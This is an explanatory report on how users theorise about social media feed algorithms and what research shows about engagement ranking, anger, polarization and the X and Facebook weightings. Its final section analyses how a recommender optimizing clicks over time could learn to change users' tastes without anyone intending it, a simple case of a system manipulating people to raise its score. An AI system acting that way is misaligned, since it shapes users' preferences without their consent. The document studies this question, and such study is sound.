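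People also tended to think that the algorithm used features they could see. Of the participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44 per cent thought it used likes, replies or similar figures. Interviewees often explain their feeds the same way, so the popularity of engagement theories is not good evidence that they are true.

### Is the phone listening?

Many people believe that apps record their conversations through the phone's microphone and use them to choose advertisements. The theory seems to predict well, since people talk about buying a tent and then see an advertisement for tents.

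Elleen Pan and colleagues looked for such recordings in *Panoptispy* (2018). They examined more than 17,000 Android apps, using automated tests to check what the apps sent over the internet. They found no evidence of apps secretly sending sound from the microphone. They did find apps sharing images and video in ways that users wouldn't expect, including a food-delivery app that sent recordings of its own screen to an outside analytics company. However, the automated tests included no conversations, and they could have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone itself.

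In 2019 the security company Wandera ran a more direct test. For half an hour a day over three days, it played pet-food commercials to an iPhone and a Samsung phone while identical phones sat in a silent room. The phones in the noisy room showed no pet-food advertisements afterwards, and their data use didn't rise noticeably. The data-use result is better evidence against constant audio recording than against transcription, since the text of an hour's conversation takes up only about 50 kilobytes.

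Neither test proves that no app ever listens, but advertisers can show people advertisements for things they have just talked about without using a microphone. Suppose two friends discuss tents over dinner, and one of them looks some up on the way home. An advertising company that knows the two phones are often in the same place, or use the same home internet connection, might show tents to both. If the friend who didn't search concluded that their phone had been listening, they would be right that a company had been tracking them but probably wrong about how. Some of these coincidences need no tracking, because people see many advertisements and remember the ones that match a recent conversation.

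In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Umar Iqbal and colleagues (2023) found that using Amazon's speakers affected the advertisements people were likely to see, and that advertisers bid up to 30 times as much to reach some of the test profiles. The finding concerns requests to the speaker, not background conversation, but it makes the suspicion that phones are listening easier to understand.

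The explanation a person accepts affects how they respond. Someone who blames the microphone will turn off apps' access to it, but the tent advertisements will keep coming if the cause is location data and a friend's searches.

### Why a real feed is harder

The task in Popowski and colleagues' experiment was easier than predicting a real feed in most respects. Participants saw posts from the bottom of the ranking as well as the top, while users of a real feed rarely see what was left out. Each pair contained a very high-ranked post and a very low-ranked one, so participants never had to judge close cases. The posts were all political, which made differences in tone or quality easier to spot. The algorithms treated everyone alike and didn't change during the session. Real users have some advantages, though, because they can watch a feed for months and compare notes with other people.

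Personalisation could make prediction harder or easier. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that "it picks what I like" may be a familiar and fairly accurate idea for a viewer who knows their own tastes. The idea would be less useful to a creator, who doesn't know the tastes of all the strangers who might see a video. Creators also want to know what would happen if they changed a post, but the researchers asked only about posts as they were.

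X's formula would probably fail on compactness because it has sixty or so predicted reactions. Part of it would also fail on availability, because the predictions never appear on the screen. Popowski and colleagues think that users of such feeds already know that engagement matters but struggle to know how a platform combines the different reactions. Among other remedies, they propose that platforms explain more precisely how much each reaction counts. X did roughly that in August 2026, and a mistaken theory spread almost immediately.

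### One report and 468 likes

On the day X published its weights, Malk told other users in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, "One report can destroy your entire post." A more precise version of this claim is that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234, the size of the weight on reports, by 0.5, the weight on likes. The division is correct, but the claim treats the weights as points that the software awards or deducts each time somebody reacts.

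The formula applies its weights to predictions of how each viewer will react, so a post's score differs from one viewer to the next. If it applied them to actual counts instead, a post with 1,000 likes and three reports would gain 500 points from the likes and lose 702 from the reports, scoring −202 in everyone's feed. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and the table leaves out other reactions.

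| Viewer | Chance of a like | Chance of a report | Like term | Report term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who enjoys such posts | 10% | 0.01% | 0.050 | −0.023 | 0.027 |
| Bob, who often reports them | 2% | 0.2% | 0.010 | −0.468 | −0.458 |

Based on these two terms, the post could do well in Alice's feed but would go to the bottom of Bob's. According to the points theory, a fourth report would lower the post's total by another 234 for everyone. Under the formula, Alice's score would stay at 0.027 unless the network's estimate of what she would do changed.

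The number 468 means that a 1-in-468 chance of a viewer reporting a post offsets a certainty that the same viewer will like it.

Mass reporting could still do harm even with the arithmetic corrected. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports could affect the network's training, moderation or other safety systems outside the formula. Someone who expects a post to lose reach after hundreds of reports may therefore be right, even if they expect it because of the 468 figure. A single report from a stranger would test the points theory better.

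Professional commentators also talk in terms of points. When Twitter released its earlier code in 2023, CSMaP described a reply as worth 27 retweets. According to the headline of Antipov's 2026 report, copying a link was worth 40 likes. Social Media Today gave the weights on replies and quotes as "points per action", but added that the penalties for reports and blocks apply only to the viewer concerned.

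The criteria from the laboratory help explain why this reading is so attractive even though its predictions are wrong. The points theory is available because posts display their likes, and compact because a single exchange rate is easy to remember.

A wrong theory of the weights can still lead to sensible advice. A creator who thinks that each copied link earns 20 points will try to make posts that people want to pass on, and if they do, the network may learn to predict more copying. But the advice can go out of date quickly. Mick's December 2026 post, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists changes to the weights since August. The weight on "not interested" fell from about 86 times the size of the weight on a like to about 79 times, even though it went from −43.2 to −55.72, because the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Mick also avoids the common mistake of thinking that each tap deducts points,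 describing the penalty as "Not a fine per tap."

Another change in that release affects anyone who studied the August weights and began asking followers to reply. X now has a label for posts that push people to respond, and according to the label's description, predicted replies to a labelled post don't count towards its rank in the feed. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was in force, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code. If it is in force, asking for replies, which made sense under the published formula, stopped working within four months.

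### Seeing more of the machinery

In their 2016 Facebook study, Eslami and colleagues gave some participants an interface with visible hints about what the algorithm was doing. Springer and Whittaker (2018) write in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* that the hints helped people form and compare several theories. But people with more theories to choose from don't necessarily choose a better one, and the 2016 study didn't score participants' predictions.

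Springer and Whittaker ran experiments with a program that estimated the mood of a piece of writing. It looked up each word as the user typed, adjusted a running score and moved a dial between negative and positive. One version showed only the dial, while the other also coloured individual words according to their effect on the score, which revealed nearly everything about how the program worked.

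The researchers first observed twelve students. Some of those who saw only the dial were baffled, and one thought the program might be responding to tone of voice. Seeing the coloured words reassured another, who worked out that "my best friend getting arrested" had come out too positive because of the words "best friend". But the student quoted in the paper's title, who had expected the program to compare the numbers of positive and negative words, became less sure after seeing the colours. The student's theory was roughly right and the display was accurate, but the student could now see individual words that didn't fit the theory.

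A second experiment with 41 people found the same pattern. Participants rated the mood of their own writing and reported what rating they thought the program had given it. Among those who saw only the dial, people with a larger gap between the two ratings judged the program much less accurate (a correlation of −0.9). Among those who saw coloured words, this relationship almost disappeared. According to a fitted equation, the colours lowered the program's perceived accuracy by about 1.4 points on the answer scale when the two ratings agreed exactly, and raised it once the gap exceeded about 1.3 points. The extra detail reassured people who were puzzled by the result, but led people who were happy with it to notice mistakes, such as a positive score for "thrilled" in "I was not thrilled".

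The experiments were small and didn't involve a feed. The writers also knew how they had felt, so they could tell when the program was wrong. Someone looking at a feed has no correct answer to compare it with, and may find it even harder to tell whether an odd detail points to a flaw in the algorithm or in their theory.

### When the controls seem to do nothing

Users could test their theories with a setting that changes the feed, provided that the setting works. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people feeds with control settings, some of which worked while others acted at random. People were more satisfied with feeds that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results weren't what they expected, they often blamed themselves. Users' belief that they have trained an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that they have.

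TikTok users who couldn't get rid of unwanted videos had the opposite experience. In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former users between December 2022 and February 2023. One said he had been seeing videos about antibiotics ever since a friend borrowed his phone to search for a health problem. Another thought a single search had shaped her feed for five weeks. Others blamed trending topics, their friends' viewing, or a video that had played repeatedly while they weren't looking.

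Nine of the 14 participants tried to remove the videos by scrolling past them as fast as they could. This was a reasonable tactic, because an earlier audit that Vera and Ghosh cite used automated accounts and found that follows, likes and how much of a video people watched had the strongest influence on TikTok's recommendations. Two people filtered out keywords. One blocked words such as "wedding", "bride" and "engaged", which removed videos with those words, but wedding videos with other labels kept appearing. Blocking a creator had a similar weakness, because other creators made the same kind of video. One participant, who couldn't get away from videos about perfect lifestyles, deleted her account.

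Vera and Ghosh define "algorithmic persistence" as the algorithm's perceived unwillingness to respond when users reject its recommendations. They also write that the algorithm resists users' attempts to escape, but their interviews can't show this. They recruited people who were actively trying to avoid some kind of video, so people who had easily succeeded were unlikely to take part. Nobody measured whether the unwanted videos became less frequent.

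A tactic could work quite well and still seem to fail. Suppose somebody watches 200 videos a day, and fast scrolling reduces the share about weddings from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Four wedding videos would still appear every day, and a person who was sick of weddings would notice all of them. Vera and Ghosh recommend an audit with automated accounts, which could show whether the tactic works. Some accounts would watch a topic and then skip it while others kept watching, and researchers would count how often the topic appeared for each group.

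## Do feeds favour what makes users angry, as users say?

Researchers who audited X's feed in 2023 found that its algorithm showed people angrier posts than a chronological feed would have. For some years, Facebook counted an angry reaction as worth several likes. Users therefore have good evidence when they say that feeds favour anger. There is much weaker evidence that an angrier feed makes people dislike each other more in the long run.

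Users often have a theory about the cause too. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said that feeds can push divisive posts to the top even when most people don't want them, because people with strong opinions react more often and more intensely. One wondered "if there's money behind that". Researchers can test most of this explanation.

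### Ten tweets from each feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them and, at the same time, the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then read both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

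The table shows how the tweets selected by the algorithm differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely a set of values varies. For scale, half a standard deviation in the height of adult men is about 3.5 centimetres.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
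| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24). After reading them, participants felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey when they read the tweets the algorithm chose: anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness. Anger rose most, but happiness also rose slightly, which users leave out when they say that the algorithm wants them angry. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their ranking systems for whether people come back, and it seemed reasonable to assume that pleasant feelings bring people back.

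Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (last row of the table). This matters because engagement ranking is often defended as giving people what they want. Some participants may have given the answer they thought they ought to give, but their answers are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm was simply supplying the political anger they would choose for themselves.

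Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Some people who complain about anger in their feeds may therefore object mostly to their opponents' anger.

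The chronological tweets all came from accounts that participants followed, whereas the algorithm could also show tweets from strangers, so some of the extra anger may come from the added tweets rather than from how the algorithm ordered them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their ratings of authors' emotions were subjective, but the language model GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets showed a similar pattern.

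Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, restricted 243 X users to the algorithmic timeline for one week and the chronological timeline for another. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, and the news came from less extreme and marginally more reliable outlets. This doesn't necessarily contradict Milli's audit, because Wang's team judged the outlets behind the news, while Milli's participants judged the tweets themselves. An angry post by an activist with no link to a news site would count in Milli's study but not in Wang's.

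Data from a larger study suggest that both audits could be right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred users would have seen in each feed in the summer of 2023. Posts by news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed, while posts by political activists appeared 27 per cent more often. Such a feed could easily contain less extreme news and more angry tweets.

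### Replying to what you object to

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on replies, of why an algorithm that predicts engagement would favour posts that people don't want. The researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a standard questionnaire about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected posts from their "For You" feed and from the accounts they followed. The researchers measured which values those posts expressed.

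The accounts people followed mostly reflected their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them. It was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and to demote posts about looking after people or protecting nature, according to the researchers' own account in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*.

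Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but this summary of the finding blurs the difference between likes and replies. People engaged with plenty of posts they agreed with, usually by tapping "like". When they replied, it was often to object. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the researchers found that the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from the far more numerous likes.

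A rare reaction can have this much influence if its weight is large, which is why the infuriating post outranked the pleasant one in the earlier invented example. Under X's August 2026 weights, one expected reply counts as much as ten expected likes.

A post can clash with a reader's values without making them angry. For example, a post praising tradition may bore a reader who cares more about the environment. The study was also observational, so Epstein's team did not test whether changing the weight on replies would make the clashing posts go away.

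The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. But Epstein also told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content. Gauthier and colleagues found some support for this in their 2023 data, where conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds. Both explanations could be true, because people can only argue with posts they see.

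The best evidence that replies were the cause comes from Nikita Bier, who worked on the feed when he was X's head of product. After the study appeared, he wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger, and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. He said that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies "a 15x boost" on posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change presumably worked because a feed has limited space, so friends' posts that start conversations displaced ragebait from strangers.

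Bier's description doesn't quite match the code. The August release adds 15 points to the reply weight between mutual followers, which raises it only fourfold, from 5 to 20. X also hasn't published the measurements behind his claim. As a former executive, Bier has little reason to invent the fault but some reason to exaggerate how well his team fixed it.

### Five likes for an angry face

Internal documents show the same problem at Facebook. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of them in 2021, and reporters used them to reconstruct how staff chose the weights and what happened afterwards.

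In 2017 Facebook was worried that people were commenting and sharing less and writing fewer posts of their own. It had recently added five emoji reactions, "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", to the familiar "like". Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook began counting each of these reactions as five likes. Staff reasoned that people who pick an emoji feel more strongly than people who tap "like". One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

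In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He said that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for people's well-being than talking to one another, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In the *Wall Street Journal* investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents, which was that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook if comments and original posts kept declining.

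Facebook measured success in points. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to how closely the people were connected. Staff built the first version of the system in little more than a month, according to an internal note reported by CNN, although a spokeswoman said that the company had drawn on significant research and tested various versions before launch.

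The change slowed the fall in comments. Time spent on Facebook declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since the new ranking had reduced BuzzFeed's traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists shared his concern.

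Political parties told Facebook something similar. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works".

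The parties were acting on a folk theory. They had good access to their own figures and may well have been right, though blaming Facebook was also a convenient excuse for attacking their opponents. Either way, the theory led them to write more negative posts, which their followers would have seen even in a chronological feed. Comparing two ways of ranking the same posts cannot detect that effect.

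By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company responded slowly and sometimes inconsistently. In 2018 it had cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In April 2019 it introduced a way to demote posts that attracted disproportionate anger, but it kept the positive weight on angry reactions, so the same click could help or harm a post. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to tap "angry" on things they disliked, which would have led Facebook to show them more of the same.

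Later in 2019 staff proposed giving different weights to different emotions, but Facebook dropped the idea at the last minute. One employee said the company was wary of treating some emotions as better than others. Another had pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes. That September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

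After Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in its ranking, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is close to a proper causal test, but Facebook adjusted other weights as part of the same effort, and the reported results cover harmful content, not how angry users felt.

Comments and reshares were a harder problem, because engagement depended on them. Facebook had been boosting posts that it expected to set off long chains of shares and comments. In spring 2020 it removed this boost for political and health information, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but according to her memo, Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a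 material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Critics of the *Post*'s article objected to its focus on anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that Facebook had raised the weight of all five reactions. Reason (2021) noted that people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. If each of these clicks had counted as five likes, a week of angry reactions would have equalled about 2.1 billion likes, compared with 55 billion for love and 63 billion actual likes. Anger would have made up less than 2 per cent of the combined total.

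The critics are right that Facebook was rewarding strong reactions in general. But angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts, so even a small share of the total could still affect those posts a lot. Two thousand angry reactions would have been worth as much to a post as 10,000 likes. The calculation also leaves out comments, which Facebook weighted much more heavily than any emoji, and a long, furious comment received the same 30 points as a long, kind one.

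### From an angry feed to an angry person

Milli's participants felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading a tweet. To study the separate question of whether such feelings last, researchers usually measure affective polarization, or how much people dislike supporters of the other party.

In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Grossmann (2023) interviews Andy Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, about the largest set of experiments. Academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed the feeds of consenting users for three months around the 2020 American election. One experiment replaced algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, one removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and one reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. All three changed people's feeds considerably, but the researchers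 found no detectable effect on polarization.

Only some of the changes to the feeds fit the idea that the algorithm promotes the worst material. People with a chronological feed saw more political content, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources nearly doubled from less than 3 per cent. But Wang and colleagues note that Facebook's algorithmic feed contained more uncivil posts than the chronological one.

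These experiments began at the end of September 2020, the same month Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, so they can't show what the algorithm did in 2018, when an angry reaction counted as much as four or five likes. They also changed the feeds of individual users while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else's algorithmic feeds. If Facebook's ranking had led the Polish party to attack its opponents, people in both the algorithmic and the chronological groups would have seen the attacks.

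In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept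 following in the chronological feed. The lack of a comparable effect could also reflect the kind of person who chooses a chronological feed.

If the researchers are right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as Meta's did, can miss an effect that the algorithm had years earlier. But neither affective polarization nor well-being changed in either direction, so the results don't support the claim that X's feed makes people hate their opponents. The feed did shift some opinions, but that is not the effect that users who complain about anger have in mind.

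*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) also found that slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions. In three experiments, 7,851 people used a video site built to resemble YouTube. They watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some, most of the recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix. The slanted recommendations did change what people watched and how long they stayed. The researchers say the results don't rule out effects from years of viewing, or on unusually susceptible people. They varied the videos' political slant but did not set out to vary how angry the videos were.

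Two other results conflict with the idea that ranking has no effect on polarization. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people reacted to short posts arguing about political and social topics. About 1,000 others then read feeds assembled from those posts. Readers found the high-engagement posts interesting and insightful, but formed more polarized and less accurate beliefs after reading them. The effects varied a good deal by topic, and the experimental platform was much simpler than a real one.

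The second result comes from a study that Gauthier's team cites. A browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds, and this did influence affective polarization. The most likely reason for the difference is that the extension moved only hostile posts. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see, and some of those changes may cancel each other out.

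### Is the algorithm a scapegoat?

The philosopher Williams argues in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that Americans blame social media for problems with much deeper causes. Polarization in the United States began rising decades before Facebook existed, as partisan radio and cable television grew and the parties realigned over civil rights. A study led by the economist Levi Boxell found that between 1996 and 2016 polarization rose most among older people, who used social media least. Another study by Boxell's team measured affective polarization in twelve wealthy countries over four decades and found that it fell in half of them, even as social media spread.

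The comparison between countries is the best of these arguments. If engagement ranking were enough to make citizens hate each other, polarization should have risen in all twelve countries. Ranking may still worsen divisions where they already exist, and Williams accepts that platforms may accelerate worrying trends.

Another of Williams's arguments looks weaker since the X experiment. He asks why, if social media is to blame, America's problems with misinformation and distrust are concentrated on the right, when platforms run the same algorithms for liberals and conservatives. But the same algorithm can affect the two groups differently. In the experiment, the shift in opinion seemed to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

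Williams is mainly arguing about what has gone wrong with American public life, and users who complain that their feeds are full of rage are making a much smaller claim. He agrees that ranking for engagement can amplify sensational and polarizing material. Facebook took advantage of the difference between the two claims in 2021, when its spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal*, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." That was a reasonable answer to a much broader accusation than the one Facebook staff made in their memos, where they wrote that the new ranking was making angry voices on the site louder.

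### Anger as a by-product

Users who believe the algorithm wants people angry are mostly right about what ranking has promoted on X and Facebook, at least in the periods that researchers and staff examined. They are also roughly right about the mechanism, since both companies gave large weights to reactions that angry people often have. They are wrong that the algorithm wants anger, because the same formula would promote recipes if people replied to them as readily as they reply to insults.

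The link between anger and engagement comes largely from people's behaviour. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much more strongly than emotional language did. A system trained to predict replies or shares will learn this pattern even if no one programs it to look for anger. Creators and politicians then notice which posts do well and write more like them. Optimizing for engagement can therefore make a feed angrier even if everyone at the company would prefer a calmer one.

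Facebook is the harder case because its formula included a term for angry reactions. But the company gave an angry face the same weight as a heart, because it wanted people to react and cared little about which reaction they chose. It also demoted posts that attracted too much anger, which it would have had no reason to do if anger had been the goal.

Anger can also be easier to remove from a feed if it is a by-product rather than a goal. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, people used the site as much as before. Milli and colleagues cite a similar result from X, where moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. Removing the reward for angry comments could hurt a company more, which is why Zuckerberg hesitated over reshares and comments long after his staff had warned him about them. None of these studies tested whether a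 system could learn to make a person angrier to get more replies later, which would be a different and more worrying process than finding posts that already annoy them.

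## Can a recommender come to manipulate its users without anyone intending it?

In simulations, recommender systems have learned to change users' tastes because the changed users clicked more, although nobody had programmed the systems to do this. It is much less clear whether any real platform's recommender does the same. Real feeds do change people, but this can be a side effect of showing them posts they will click on today. It is more worrying if a recommender shows a post because of the change the post will cause.

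"Manipulate" normally implies intent, so the answer also depends on whether software can have an aim that none of its makers had.

### Two items and two periods

Suppose a recommender whose objective is clicks shows a user one item in each of two periods. Item A gets 0.5 clicks on average whenever it appears. Item B gets only 0.4 the first time, but seeing it changes the user's taste, so it gets 0.8 the second time.

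A short-sighted ranker, which maximizes only immediate expected clicks, shows A because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The choice is the same in the second period, so it shows A again. A ranker that optimizes over both periods together compares four plans.

| Plan | Total clicks if B changes the user | Total clicks if B can't change the user |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, then B | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
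| B, then A | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, then B | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.8 |

The planning ranker shows B twice, because 1.2 is more than 1.0. If B couldn't change the user, showing it twice would earn 0.8, and the ranker would show A instead. Its choice of B therefore depends on B changing the user.

Showing B twice can still score higher than showing A twice if the ranker gives later clicks less weight than present ones. If it multiplies later clicks by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, B scores higher whenever 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is greater than one third.

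The change could be good or bad. B could be opera, which many people enjoy more once they have heard some, or a video that makes viewers afraid of their neighbours. The ranker would rank B the same way in either case, because its objective counts only clicks. Whether "manipulation" fits depends on things the objective leaves out, such as whether the user would welcome the change if they knew about it.

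### When does software have an aim?

Someone watching the planning ranker might say it wants to change the user. Daniel Dennett, who named the intentional stance, thought such a statement could be literally true if it predicted the ranker's behavior well enough.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, they work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally to get what it wants.

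The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. Dennett thought it also works, to some extent, on chess computers, clams and thermostats. An electrician used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning wants the best route to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

Dennett controversially claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. If he is right, then "wants" used as a working prediction, one of the three meanings distinguished earlier, becomes literally true when the prediction is successful enough.

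One objection is that this makes it far too easy to have desires. A lectern could count as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, since it always does. Dennett replied that the intentional stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. The same reply rules out some folk theories, such as "The algorithm wants me to see whatever it shows me", which is consistent with every possible feed and so can't be used to predict what a user will see.

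Robert Nozick raised a different objection. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement from the particles involved, with no need to ascribe beliefs to us. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on the observer's limitations. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and vocal sounds, all with much the same effect on the market. Someone who predicted only the movements would not see what they had in common.

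An engineer who can calculate every score in a feed could miss a pattern in the same way. If the platform removed item B, the planning ranker might switch to item C, which changes the user's taste by different means. "It shows whatever raises later clicks" would describe what the two choices have in common, which a list of scores doesn't.

Even so, "it wants to change the user" probably ascribes too much to the ranker. Dennett made the same point about saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold. The same device could control the water level in a tank, so it has no concept of heat. He thought that more specific beliefs become appropriate as a system gains more ways of sensing the world and acting on it. The planning ranker may store only the fact that starting with B leads to 1.2 clicks. It need not represent the user's taste, let alone represent changing it. People who know its objective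 can also predict its behavior well from the design stance, without mentioning wants.

### Reasons that nobody had in mind

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do this, because its foster parents will then have only one chick to feed. But the cuckoo doesn't know the reason, and nobody thought of it while the behaviour was evolving. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse summarises Dennett's view that organisms have reasons for what they do even when they can't represent those reasons or give them to anyone.

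Dennett used the idea to answer a common argument that computers can't really think because their states get their content from a programmer, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right. He replied that human thoughts get their content from outside too, because natural selection designed us. If he was right, a purpose doesn't need a person who had it first, and repeated testing could give a recommender a purpose much as natural selection gave one to the cuckoo's push. A company might keep a version of its feed because it got more clicks, without knowing that it got them by changing people's tastes.

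Critics have attacked several parts of this account. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) agrees that a purely physical description misses real patterns in natural selection, but objects that the supposed beliefs of "Mother Nature" do not help explain them. One might go further and say that the rationale itself is redundant once we have described the pattern of variation and survival.

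That seems too strong for recommenders, because the rationale leads to a prediction. A version of the feed that survived testing because it changes people's tastes should lose its advantage among users whose tastes it can't change, while one that survived because it finds better posts should keep its advantage among them. A company that knew only that the version had won could not predict which would happen.

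Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises a more serious difficulty, from the philosopher Elliott Sober, which is that selection only eliminates things and doesn't create them. Suppose an animal inherits a useful trait from its mother, and an uncle without the trait dies young. Mutation and inheritance explain why the animal has the trait, and the uncle's death doesn't. Similarly, when a company tests two versions of a feed and discards one, the test doesn't explain why the other behaves as it does, because that behavior came from an engineer's choice or an accident of training.

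Karen Neander replies, in an argument Nanay also discusses, that selection can help to explain a trait when the effects of selection accumulate. They accumulate when a company builds each new version of a recommender from the previous winner. Earlier tests then determine which versions the company can try next, so they help to explain the eventual design. Philosophers have not settled the dispute about organisms, but it is fairly clear that a long series of tests can build up an effect in a recommender that no one planned, even though each test only chooses among versions somebody has made.

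### Does the user's taste matter to the score?

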